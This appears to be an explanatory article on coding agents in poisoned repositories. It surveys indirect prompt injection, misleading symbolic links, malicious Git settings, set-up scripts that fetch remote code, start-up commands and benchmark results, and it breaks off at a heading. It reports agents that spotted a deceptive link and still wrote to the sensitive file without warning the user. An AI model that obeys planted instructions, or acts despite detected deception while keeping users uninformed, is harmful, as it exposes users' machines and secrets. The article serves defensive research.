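# Training coding agents to treat their working environment as possibly adversarial

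## Why might a coding agent's working environment be hostile?

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop to finish a software task. Developers use these agents in repositories, the folders that hold a project's code and history. Much of that content comes from people the developer has never met, and a few of them mean harm. A page of documentation may contain instructions aimed at the agent, or a package with a familiar-looking name may install a stranger's code. Training an agent to treat its working environment as possibly adversarial means teaching the model to expect such attacks and still finish the user's task.

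### The loop and the context

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the model's tool calls, loads settings and asks the user for approval. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages the context, which is all the text the model receives as input at a given moment.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex CLI handles a user's request. The harness adds the request to the end of a list that already holds standing instructions, tool descriptions, permission rules, any project instructions and a note on the current folder. The model receives the whole list and returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list a directory. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the list and queries the model again.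 This can go on for hundreds of calls before the model produces a message for the user and the turn ends.

In Bolin's example, a user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a README, the file that introduces a project. The model requests a command that prints the README, and the file's text comes back as the next item in the list. From then on, that text is part of the model's input, whoever wrote it. Willison's *How coding agents work* shows the same step with a weather lookup, using a simplified transcript in which the tool's result appears inside the user's turn, marked only by a tag.

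A coding agent reads file contents and command outputs in the same context as the user's messages, the system instructions, saved notes from earlier sessions and the project's instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which tells agents how to work in the project. The agent also acts with the user's permissions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can run any command that the user could run from the same terminal.

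### Setting up a cloned project

In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) gave several agents a routine programming task. The user has just cloned a project (copied it from a hosting site) and wants the agent to read the files, install the dependencies and check that the main module loads.

On an honest project, such a run might begin with the harness loading the instruction file, which the maintainers wrote, before the model does anything. The agent then opens the README, which may have had dozens of contributors, and the list of packages the project needs. When it runs the install command, the package manager fetches those packages and their dependencies from a public index, and some of them execute set-up code during installation. The model receives the installer's messages as a tool result. Loading the main module then runs the project's code and its packages'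 code together.

The user wrote only three sentences of this material, and it is hard to tell from the project folder how many strangers wrote the rest. Bagmar and Saraf cite an older count by Zimmermann and colleagues, who found that installing an average package from npm, the JavaScript registry, means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. This exposure existed before coding agents, but a developer typing the command might notice a misspelled name or an odd web address before pressing enter. An agent removes that moment. It follows the project files, the package manager follows its command, and nobody compares the package's name, source and version with what the developer wanted.

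### Instructions that arrive as data

An indirect prompt injection is an attacker's instruction placed in content that the agent reads while doing someone else's task. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They pointed out that once an application feeds retrieved documents to a model, anyone who can put text in those documents can steer the model remotely. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. The routes they listed included code imported from public repositories.

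Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. A properly built database query keeps outside input in a slot where the engine can never execute it as a command. A language model has no such slot because it predicts the next token, a small unit of text, from all the tokens before it, including both the user's request and a stranger's README. Labels mark who is speaking, and developers train models to rank the speakers (the instruction hierarchy), but a model has to learn to respect the labels because its architecture doesn't enforce them. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem and recommends limiting what a deceived system can do.

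In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how weak speaker labels are inside a model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell the labels apart. Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output. If the labels determined how the model represented the speaker, the probe would have identified these messages as tool output, but on four open-weight models it still put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88%.

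In a further test, an agent summarised web pages containing the same order to send out a private file, framed in 212 different ways. Across 1,000 attempts, the order succeeded 2% of the time when the probe rated it least like user text and 70% of the time when it rated it most like user text. Ye and colleagues conclude that models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds. A model that resists attacks it saw in training may therefore have memorised how they look without learning to tell where text comes from, and a new phrasing could get through. That is a serious worry for any training method, though the probing covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Plain injections mostly failed in the same paper, with five of the six models tested following the planted order in at most 2% of attempts.

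Some traps contain no instructions. If a requirements file lists the wrong package name, an agent that separated data from instructions perfectly would still install the package. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) studies planted guidance that reads like ordinary engineering conventions and leads the agent to write insecure code. Links, hooks and configuration files can mislead an agent in other ways. The hostile environment is therefore a wider problem than prompt injection, and an agent needs some sense of what it is handling as well as where the text it reads came from.

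### Who the attacker is

A threat model describes an attacker's abilities, goals and knowledge. Threat models for repositories usually start with an attacker who can write to the project but has no other access to the victim.

An attacker can get malicious content into a project in several ways. A project's owner can publish a malicious project, and *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that fake stars, the hosting site's mark of approval, can make one look popular. An outside contributor can submit a pull request. *WebTrap* (2026) notes that the request can change the README, the instruction file or the configuration, but that the contributor cannot see the victim's private folders. Someone who hijacks a maintainer's account gains control of a project that people already trust. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (Day, Yadlapalli and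 colleagues, 2026) also describes an attacker who has compromised one of the project's dependencies.

The published threat models differ mainly in how much of the project the attacker controls and in what counts as success.

| Work | What the attacker controls | Aim | Out of the attacker's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day and colleagues | Files and file names in the repository | An unauthorised command on the victim's machine | The system prompt and network traffic |
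| Zhu and colleagues | Any file in the repository | A script that sends out a secret | Knowledge of the user's request, settings and machine |
| Bagmar and Saraf | Documentation and set-up files, plus packages or a package server of the attacker's own | A wrong, untrusted or vulnerable package | The official package index and the developer's machine |
| *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* | One instruction file | Working but insecure code | The request, the model, the agent's configuration and the tests |

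An attacker who does not know the user's request has to put the trap somewhere that many different tasks will lead the agent, such as the instruction file, the build configuration or the tests. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* assumes an attacker who also knows which class of weakness the victim's task is prone to. The attacker cannot watch the victim's session in any of the four cases, but anyone can test an attack on their own copy of a public agent.

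The user's approval gives less protection than it seems to. Day and colleagues assume that the developer has already marked the folder as trusted, after which many actions run without further approval. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user must approve file edits and shell commands, but recent versions start interactive sessions in an automatic mode. Anthropic says that in this mode a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones.

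Such differences between harnesses can determine whether an agent notices a threat. Bagmar and Saraf ran Claude Opus 4.8 in two harnesses on the same repository, which pointed to an untrusted package server. The agent caught the problem in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code and in 9 of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. With another model and a different server address, the agent caught it in 0 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 10 of 10 in Copilot CLI. Training changes only the model, so a result from one harness may not hold in another.

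### Malicious users, malicious third parties and suspected tests

Much work on AI safety is about getting models to refuse users who want something harmful. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get unsafe output from a model, from indirect prompt injection, which can aim at anything the user did not want, even an answer in the wrong language. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also leaves human misuse of AI to a separate literature.

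The user is the victim of a poisoned repository. The planted request may look harmless, such as a request to run a set-up script, so a model that has learned only to refuse dangerous topics has no reason to refuse it. The request is wrong because of its source. Chu ranks the environment below the developer, the operator and the user as a source of instructions, and attributes indirect prompt injection to agents that in practice treat the environment as an authority.

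An agent may also notice that a repository looks staged and conclude that an evaluator built it. That belief could make it more careful than it would be in real work, or less careful if nothing real seems to be at stake. Either way, its score would be misleading. Day and colleagues tested for this effect in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by adding a prefix about prompt injection testing to the project folder's name. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's goal is carried out, fell by 3 percentage points, which is within the noise. The model mentioned prompt injection in 2.2% of sessions and took the name as a description of the project's purpose. More capable models may well conclude that they are being tested.

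### What the agent has to do

The most obvious requirement is that the agent ignore planted instructions while still following legitimate ones, since instruction files exist for agents to follow. When Day and colleagues put a security policy into AGENTS.md that forbade running scripts found in the repository, the success rate of an attack in the README fell from 25.7% to 10.2%. But an attacker could have used the same file to make the attack more likely to succeed. The agent therefore has to judge whether an instruction serves what the user wanted, which it can't tell from the file's name.

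An agent also has to check what an artifact really is before acting on it. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests of misleading package names, agents went ahead with the attacker's package in 91 runs. In 68 of those, the agent flagged the problem afterwards, when the attacker's code could already have run. Before Opus 4.8 refused the package from the untrusted server, it downloaded the file without installing it, unpacked it and read the code.

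An agent that notices planted content needs to tell the user, because if it only works around the content, the next person who clones the project will still be exposed. Zhu and colleagues record an alert when the agent flags the planted content as suspicious, warns the user or refuses to carry it out. They score alerts separately from the attack's success, which is useful because explicit security rules made their agents raise more alerts but did not clearly reduce successful attacks. Often the warning came too late.

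The agent should still finish the job. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an account of training against an automated attacker, describes rewarding defending models for resisting the attack and completing the original task, on the grounds that a model that merely does less is harder to attack but no more useful. For the cloned project, this means installing the package the developer intended from the proper index and reporting the line that pointed elsewhere. If nothing is wrong with the project, the agent should set it up. The agents that Bagmar and Saraf tested did so without any false warnings, though the researchers concede that the set of harmless projects was narrow.

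## How can a link, a hook or a config file misrepresent itself?

Besides source code, a repository can contain links that point to other files, config files that tools read when they start, and hooks that run commands when certain events occur. Developers rely on all of these for ordinary work, but an attacker who can write to the project can use them to make a harmful action look routine.

How much training can help depends on what the model sees. An instruction file is plain text, so all of it enters the model's context. A symbolic link (a file system entry that opens a file at another path) looks like any other file until someone checks where it leads. Training can change how a model reads text and what it checks before it acts, but it has no effect on commands that run while the harness is still opening the folder, before the model has received any input.

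The risk a file poses depends on when it takes effect as well as on its type. Git, the program that records a project's history, has settings that name helper programs for it to run. A careful model could inspect those settings before running a Git command, but if the harness runs Git during start-up, they take effect before the model can inspect anything.

| Artifact | Ordinary use | Possible deception | What the model can see |
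|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Gives agents the project's conventions | Harmful guidance reads like a convention | The full text |
| Symbolic link | Lets one file appear in several places | A harmless name leads to a sensitive file elsewhere | The name, and the destination if it checks |
| Git hook or helper setting | Runs tests or speeds up Git | A routine Git command starts the attacker's program | The script or setting, if it looks before using Git |
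| Set-up script | Prepares a project for first use | The script fetches and runs code from outside the project | The script, but not the code it will fetch |
| Tool or editor configuration | Starts the tools a project needs | Opening or trusting the folder starts the attacker's program | Often nothing until the program has run |

### Text the model reads

*Claude Code Agent Security Risks*, a rating of the tool by the security company Adversa AI, notes that Claude Code loads a project's instruction file without checking the contents. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog*, since 18 September 2026 Claude Code has read AGENTS.md in projects that have no CLAUDE.md. An attacker who puts malicious instructions in an AGENTS.md written for other agents may therefore reach Claude Code's users too.

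A config file appears to come from the project's maintainers, but anyone whose change they accepted may have written part of it. The model can read the whole file without learning who wrote a given line, or why. An attacker can therefore plant a convention that leads agents to write insecure code, and the harm appears only in the finished program. Training a model to rank the user's request above the file helps when the two conflict, but a bad convention may not conflict with anything the user asked for.

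Some text is harmless by itself but dangerous because of something else in the project. For example, a README may include an instruction to add a line to a settings file, as many legitimate READMEs do. The agent can't tell from the README alone whether it should comply, because that depends on what the settings file really is.

### Links that lead out of the project

Developers use symbolic links to avoid keeping several copies of one file. A project might have one shared settings file, with a link to it in each folder that needs it, and an edit through any link changes the shared file. But a link can also point outside the project, and its name can be unrelated to its destination.

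*GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz in July 2026, describes an attack of this kind on six coding assistants. The researchers built a repository in which what looked like a settings file was a link to a sensitive file in the user's home folder, such as the list of keys that can log in to the machine. When the user told the agent to set up the project, the agent followed an instruction in the README to add text to the settings file. This changed the sensitive file, which could give the attacker lasting access to the computer.

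All six assistants followed the link, but they differed in what they showed the user and when.

| Assistant | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the edit | Fixed |
| Claude Code | An approval prompt with the link's name | Rejected the report, though recent versions warn about links |
| Augment | No prompt at all | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |
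| Cursor | A preview of the edit with the link's name | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | An approval prompt with the link's name | Fixed |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the edit | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |

Amazon Q Developer identified the link in its reasoning but still wrote to the file it pointed to. Augment's agent said in the chat that the settings file was really a configuration file for the user's shell, the program that runs terminal commands, and then edited it without asking. Claude Code's model also identified the real target in its reasoning, but the approval prompt showed the user only the harmless name.

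Wiz does not say how many attempts it made, so its report doesn't show how often this happens. But the agents in these cases noticed the deception and still did not stop or warn the user. Training that rewarded a model for mentioning the link in its reasoning would have rewarded Amazon Q even though the attack succeeded.

A harness can deal with links more reliably than a model can, because finding a link's destination has one correct answer, which a program can work out before every edit. Wiz recommends that tools find the real destination before they display a prompt, warn the user if it is outside the project, and write nothing to disk until the user approves. But harnesses can make the same mistake as users. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) records a flaw, since fixed, that let Claude Code read a file through a link even if the user had forbidden it to read that file.

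The history of Claude Code's warning is unclear. Anthropic told Wiz that it had added the warning on 5 February 2026, nine days before Wiz's report, as part of its own security work. It says the warning arrived in version 2.1.32, but Wiz lists its Claude Code results under the later version 2.1.42. A difference between the tool's interfaces might explain this. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026) relayed a researcher's finding in November that Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor still hid a link's real destination in its approval window, although Anthropic had fixed the command-line version. Anthropic closed the researcher's report as "informative", a label vendors use for reports they do not treat as security flaws.

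A link can also trick an agent into overwriting its own configuration. In Adversa AI's *SymJack*, from May 2026, the agent does this through what looks like an ordinary file copy, and the attacker's code runs the next time the agent starts. The technique worked on six agents. Anthropic rejected the report but now displays the real path, according to Adversa AI, while Google and Cursor declined it. The latter two did fix the flaw that Wiz reported, so vendors do not seem to have settled who is responsible for misleading links.

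### Git commands that start other programs

A Git hook is a script that Git runs automatically at a set point, such as just before it records a change. Teams use hooks to run tests or tidy up code. Git settings can also specify outside programs for Git to run, for example to find changed files faster or to verify signatures.

A Git command that lists changed files appears only to read the project, but if the project's Git settings name a helper program, Git runs it with the user's permissions. Nothing in the command shows that this will happen. Anthropic classes this kind of status check as a read-only command, which Claude Code runs without asking, even in manual mode. That classification is correct for an ordinary project, but if someone has altered the Git settings, it holds only if the harness disables the helper first.

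Dangerous settings can be hard to recognise. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry describes searching for a setting that would make Claude Code's background Git commands run an attacker's program. Several obvious candidates failed because the tool ran Git without an interactive terminal or with options that disabled the helper programs. A less familiar setting for checking signatures worked, and a model that had learned a short list of suspicious settings could easily have missed it. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

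An ordinary Git clone does not copy a project's local settings, so an attacker has to deliver malicious settings some other way, such as in a shared archive, a synchronised folder or on a USB stick. This limits the attack considerably, though people do give agents archives from clients and folders from colleagues.

An attacker might also persuade the agent to make the malicious configuration change itself. CSO reported on a flaw in Cursor in which a prompt injection could lead the agent to write to poorly protected Git settings. The next Git event would then run the attacker's command outside the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the harness runs the model's commands. Novee, the security company that found the flaw, knew of no real attacks, and Cursor has fixed it. A model trained to treat its environment as possibly adversarial might have stopped this attack, which depended on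 the model obeying the injected text and making the edit. After the edit, the model's Git commands would have looked normal.

### Set-up scripts that fetch code later

Many projects need a first-time setup step that downloads data, creates local files or retrieves settings from a server. The setup script may be short and easy to read, but what it retrieves can change at any time.

For *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, a report for Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme, 0DIN, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) built a repository in which no file contained the harmful code and asked Claude Code to get the project running. The agent installed the packages and tried to use the program, which stopped with an error message that gave a set-up command as the fix. Claude Code ran the command, and its script retrieved a value from an internet record the attacker controlled and executed it, which gave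 the attacker remote control of the machine. The terminal displayed only two ordinary progress messages.

Each step was a reasonable response to the one before. The error message was true, since the program did need the set-up step, and a good developer would follow documented advice. The attacker could also replace the harmful code without touching the repository, so a reviewer who compared two versions of the project would not see the change.

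Hall and Engelbrecht stress that the agent never had a chance to inspect the harmful code. But the script that downloaded it was in the repository, and an agent that opened the script could have seen that it would run whatever came back from the internet. The agent could have known that nobody had checked the downloaded code, though not whether it was harmful. It is hard to say whether that is reason enough to stop, because many legitimate installers also download and run code.

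Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show the user everything a set-up command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch. They advise developers to treat set-up scripts in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code, whatever the agent recommends. They describe one demonstration but give no success rate, and they don't report a fix or a response from Anthropic.

### Commands that run before the model's first turn

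When a developer opens a folder, the harness may automatically run Git to get the current branch and the list of changed files for the model's context. It may also start extra tools specified in the project's configuration.

In September 2026, Manifold Security published eight flaws in seven coding agents that involved this background work. In each case, the project's Git settings could name a program that the harness would start by running a routine Git command. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the program ran with the user's permissions, outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, it ran before the user had accepted the prompt to trust the folder. Manifold said the vulnerability was "not in the model", and according to the security advisory for the agent goose, the attacker's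 program runs before goose contacts a model.

By 1 September, goose, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex had fixes, as did one of the two flaws in Claude Code. The other Claude Code flaw still worked when Manifold retested it that day, as did those in Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build. paddo (2026), in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, collected the vendors' responses:

- OpenAI published three security records for Codex.
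- Alibaba accepted the report about Qwen Code.
- Anthropic closed both of its reports as duplicates.
- xAI closed the report about Grok Build as a duplicate of one that it had already labelled informative.
- The makers of Hermes Agent had not assessed their report after six contacts from Manifold.

Code editors had met the same problem years earlier, and in 2021 VS Code stopped running Git in folders the user had not yet trusted. Claude Code made a similar change in November 2025, but Manifold found the old start-up behaviour again in a version from June 2026. paddo attributes the recurrence to Anthropic's repair, which removes dangerous settings at each point where Claude Code calls Git. Every new feature that uses Git therefore needs the same protection, and the flaw that remained open in September was in a cloud review feature that lacked it. Waiting to run Git until the user accepted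 the trust dialog would have protected new features automatically, at least up to that point.

Some start-up commands run after that dialog but before the user has typed a request. Datadog's *Before the first prompt* (2026) describes one in Codex and one in Claude Code. In Codex, the project's configuration could define a tool server (a local program that offers the agent extra tools), and Codex would start it immediately. In Claude Code, project settings could change where the harness looked for Git, so its background checks ran a substitute from the repository. Neither attack needed a response from the model or the user's approval of a command. Datadog reports no fix for either and notes that both vendors tell developers to open only repositories they trust. Datadog itself recommends opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that holds no passwords or keys.

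Datadog turned to these routes because Codex already has a safeguard for a more obvious one, the coding agent's own hooks. These hooks can run a command when a session begins, and Codex makes the user review each hook's exact definition before it can run. However, a definition can call a script, and the review does not cover the script's contents.

A project can also make the harness treat it as trusted when the user hasn't accepted it. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-40068 Claude Code arbitrary code execution via git worktree commondir trust dialog*, an attacker could do this in some 2026 versions of Claude Code by including a file that made an unknown folder look like one the user had already accepted.

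Criminals already use start-up commands. Microsoft (2026) documented a campaign in which attackers posed as recruiters and persuaded developers to clone and trust their projects. Some of the projects contained an editor task that ran as soon as the developer opened the folder, then downloaded more code. Datadog also cites three malicious npm packages that installed Claude Code hooks that ran each time the developer reopened the project.

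These attacks happen when the model is not running, so no training method can prevent them. The harness or the machine's owner has to do that. A model that later came across the configuration could still tell the user, who could then replace any stolen passwords.

### What does a user accept by trusting a folder?

Vendors and researchers disagree about who is responsible once the user has accepted the trust dialog. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) showed that a project could have Claude Code start a tool server of the attacker's choosing as soon as the user accepted. Anthropic replied that a user who trusts a folder consents to its entire configuration. On this view, running a command is intended behaviour unless it happens before the dialog, in which case it is a vulnerability. Anthropic gave Wiz much the same answer about links, adding that the user had also approved the edit.

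There is a reasonable case for putting the boundary at the trust dialog, since development tools eventually have to run a project's code and someone has to decide when that is acceptable. Adversa AI does not dispute Anthropic's right to do this, but complains that the dialog does not describe what the user is agreeing to. Someone who agrees to trust a folder is probably thinking of the code inside it, and may not realise that a program will start immediately with access to files all over the machine.

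Adversa AI compared the dialogs of four command-line agents. Accepting was the default answer in all four, and once the user accepted, the agent would start the project's tool servers. Gemini CLI's dialog listed the servers by name, Cursor's mentioned them without a list, and Claude Code's and GitHub Copilot CLI's asked only whether the user trusted the folder. An earlier version of Claude Code had warned that the servers could run code and had let the user trust the folder with the servers switched off, but Anthropic dropped that option in version 2.1.

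Wiz applies the same reasoning to single edits. If an approval prompt names one file and the edit changes another, the user doesn't know about the actual change and hasn't approved it.

A similar argument arose over a Cursor feature that creates a separate copy of a project for the agent to work in. The feature ran a set-up command from a project file before Cursor asked the user whether to trust the project. Unlike local Git settings, this file is included in an ordinary clone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* reports that Cursor moved the command behind the trust prompt within three days, then closed the report as informative, partly because the victim has to clone or open a hostile repository first. Manifold, which found the flaw, replied that cloning repositories is what the product is for.

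Whatever its formal position on responsibility, Anthropic has not always treated the user's acceptance as settling the matter, and it has limited what a project can do with the user's trust. Vulners' *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* lists an older trust dialog as a vulnerability because it did not explain that Claude Code could execute files in the folder without further confirmation. Anthropic now documents a separate approval prompt for a project's tool servers, though some sessions skip it. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Code Permission Modes* (2026), since autumn 2026 Claude Code has ignored a project's attempt to turn off permission prompts and started in manual mode instead.

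The argument that the user consented is weak in automated build systems, where Claude Code can run on a pull request with no user present and no trust dialog. Adversa AI showed that a pull request could define a tool server that would start on the build machine and could read the credentials stored for that job. The company advises against running Claude Code automatically on pull requests from untrusted contributors.

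## How do benchmarks test whether an agent notices a poisoned repository?

A demonstration like Wiz's shows that an attack can work, but not how often. A benchmark runs the same kind of attack on agents many times under fixed conditions and counts the successes. Researchers can then compare two agents, or one model before and after training.

An attack can fail because the agent recognised it, or because it never opened the planted file, overlooked the instruction in it or got stuck on something else. Failed attacks are easy to count, but training agents to notice deception requires a test that distinguishes these causes. Most published tests do so only partly.

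### The parts of a test

A benchmark plants its attack in a project called the host repository. For CIPR (Coding in Poisoned Repos), Zhu and colleagues chose 20 popular open-source projects as hosts, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. Every project had a test suite, a build configuration and at least two resolved issues, so each could be used for several tasks. *RepoGuardBench*, a benchmark for open-weight models that developers run on their own machines, mostly uses 80 synthetic tasks that each require a fix in one file, plus 14 hand-picked repairs that span several files. Synthetic projects are easier to control, but a small one gives the agent little to read besides the attack.

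The user's task determines which files the agent opens and which commands it runs. CIPR has four tasks: set up the project, run its tests and make sure they pass, fix a reported bug, and add a requested feature. Day and colleagues instead asked their agent to explain what the code does and how it is organised, because such an open-ended question makes an agent read widely.

*RepoGuardBench* puts its attacks in READMEs, issue reports, code comments, test logs and instruction files. CIPR places malicious code in the build configuration when the task is to set up the project, and in a test file for the other three tasks. The harmful command is in that file itself in half of the runs, and in the rest it is in a helper script several folders down that the file calls, which is harder to spot.

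Researchers also have to keep Git from revealing which files they planted. Git lists files that haven't been committed (recorded in the project's history), so an agent that checks the project's status would see the planted files listed as new. Day and colleagues therefore commit everything before the agent starts. They recommend that others do the same, though they did not measure how much leaving the files uncommitted changes the results.

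The attacker's goal has to resemble real harm, do no damage in the test and leave evidence that a program can detect. CIPR's malicious command sends a file from the machine to an outside server. The script that Day and colleagues planted only prints two unique markers. *CodeIPI*, one of the model tests in the Inspect Evals collection that the UK AI Security Institute hosts, has three kinds of goal: leaking a secret, running a command, and changing a file that will take effect later, such as a Git hook.

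These tests run in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. Isolation can make an attack harder to score. CodeIPI's container has no network connection, so a stolen secret can never leave it, and the benchmark instead checks for the secret in the agent's commands and messages. CIPR keeps the connection but runs a stand-in for the attacker's server inside the container.

Finally, an oracle decides what happened in each run. Programs make good oracles for concrete events, such as whether CIPR's stand-in server received the secret. Bagmar and Saraf check which packages were installed, in which version and from which index, but they found this insufficient. If the malicious package is absent, the agent may have refused it or the installation may have failed for an unrelated reason, so they also check whether the agent flagged the threat.

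Researchers usually use another model to judge whether an agent flagged something, because this requires interpreting language. CIPR uses GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of human annotators on 192 transcripts, and each found alerts in 20. GPT-4o missed three of the alerts that the annotators found and wrongly reported three others, so its overall rate was right even though 15% of the alerts it reported were wrong.

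A single model can be an unreliable judge of whether an agent acted on a malicious instruction. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested two agents on skill files, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. Three models judged each agent's behavior. They agreed moderately well about Google's Gemini CLI but no better than chance about Qwen Code, where relying on one judge could have changed the result by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers took a majority vote and added fixed rules for clear cases, and the resulting labels agreed well with human ones.

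### Four rates

Suppose a benchmark consists of N runs. For run i, let Aᵢ be 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let Wᵢ be 1 if the agent raises an alert, and let Tᵢ be 1 if it completes the user's task. Summing over all the runs gives four rates:

- Attack success rate: ASR = ΣAᵢ / N
- Alert rate: AR = ΣWᵢ / N
- Task success rate: TSR = ΣTᵢ / N
- Safe-useful rate: ΣTᵢ(1 − Aᵢ) / N

The safe-useful rate is the share of runs in which the agent finishes the job and the attack fails. An agent that refuses every request has the best possible attack success rate (ASR), zero, but its safe-useful rate is also zero.

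ASR and AR are separate counts, and a run can fall into any of four groups:

| | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent raises an alert | It noticed in time, or the attack failed anyway | It noticed too late, or noticed and carried on |
| Agent raises no alert | The attack failed unnoticed | The attack succeeded unnoticed |

The two totals alone do not show how many runs are in each group. A model with 20% ASR and 20% AR might have stopped every attack it noticed, or might have noticed only the attacks that had already succeeded.

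Zhu and colleagues don't count general security advice as an alert, or avoiding the attack by accident. But noticing the planted content seems to be enough, even if the agent never tells the user. An agent that identified a misleading link and followed it anyway, as Amazon Q Developer did, could therefore score an alert.

### What CIPR found

In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the Codex harness and let it act without asking for permission. They varied which of the four tasks the agent was given, how the request was worded, and what extra instructions the user gave.

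The wording came in four styles: a plain baseline, a chatty and vague version, a very short version that left out most of the details, and a vague version with typing errors. The researchers sorted 635 real prompts from social media screenshots into 15 styles, then kept the three that differed most from the baseline in a pilot on part of the benchmark. Choosing styles by their pilot results tends to exaggerate their effect.

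The extra instructions had three settings: none, ordinary productivity skills, and the same skills plus security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. Four tasks, four styles and three settings made 48 combinations. Each combination had 40 runs, covering 20 projects and two versions of the attack, for a total of 1,920. Zhu and colleagues did not repeat identical runs, so the results capture differences between projects better than random variation between identical runs.

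The user's task made the largest difference. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals for the uncertainty from the limited number of runs.

| Task | Carrier | ASR | AR | Task success | Safe-useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% [41.1–50.0] | 9.4% | 68.7% | 34.9% |
| Prepare the environment | Build configuration | 24.9% [21.2–28.9] | 34.9% | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% [11.9–18.2] | 1.5% | 45.8% | 36.7% |
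| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% [6.4–11.5] | 1.3% | 48.3% | 44.7% |

Running the tests was the most dangerous request. In about a third of these runs (the task success rate minus the safe-useful rate), the agent completed the task but also leaked the secret. A user who checked only that the tests passed would have had no reason to suspect the leak.

Bug fixing had the lowest attack success rate (ASR), but the agent raised an alert in only 1.3% of those runs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that bug fixing is more selective work, so the agent is less likely to execute the poisoned file. If so, vigilance contributed little to the low ASR, and a different bug in the same project could have led the agent to execute the file.

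They explain the high rate for running tests by how the agent regards the files. In their example from the web library axios, an agent setting up the project read the package file, noticed a suspicious installation hook and gave a warning before running it. When asked to run the tests, the agent treated the poisoned test file as ordinary test code and kept fixing and rerunning. This explanation is plausible, but the two cases differ in both the task and the file that carried the attack, so the package file may have looked more suspicious than the test file. Comparing test running with bug fixing avoids that problem because test files carry the attack in both.

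An agent can also trigger the attack without reading it. In the runs without extra instructions, the agent opened the planted file in 86.4% of set-up runs and 72.3% of test runs. Once it had opened the file, the attack succeeded 26.4% of the time in set-up and 51.3% in testing. Together with the overall success rates, these figures imply that about a fifth of the successful attacks happened in runs where the agent never opened the file. A package manager or test runner will execute code that the model hasn't seen. The same calculation implies that nearly all the alerts came from runs where the agent had opened the file. In runs where it hadn't, better judgement about text would not have helped unless the model had also learned to look at files before running commands.

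Zhu and colleagues describe the difference between tasks as up to 4.5-fold, but 45.5% is about 5.3 times 8.6%. They also give two opposite explanations for why very short prompts lowered ASR from 25.8% to 20.5%. In one passage, they write that the agent explored the project more thoroughly and found the poisoned files, while in another they write that it "simply does less".

Short prompts did not raise the alert rate, and task success fell from 62.3% to 54.7%. The safe-useful rate was also slightly lower than with the baseline prompt. The short prompts probably made the agent do less work. In the example project, it made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and ran two test commands instead of six, so it stopped before reaching the trap.

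Another discrepancy affects the safe-useful rate. One table gives a task success rate of 64.3% for the runs without extra instructions, and another gives 36.8% for what appear to be the same runs. The attack and alert rates match in both tables, so the task scores are in doubt, along with everything that depends on them, including the 34.9% for running tests.

The same caution applies to comparisons between harnesses, because an agent that gets little done has fewer chances to trigger an attack. GPT-5.4 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 22.6% in Codex and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source harness, but it also completed fewer tasks in OpenCode. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ASR of 6.6% in Claude Code, but according to the table it completed no tasks in 610 runs, which looks more like a problem with the set-up or scoring than a result of the agent's behavior. Running tests was still the riskiest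 task in every combination of model and harness, although in OpenCode its ASR was less than a percentage point higher than that of setting up the project.

### Noticing without stopping

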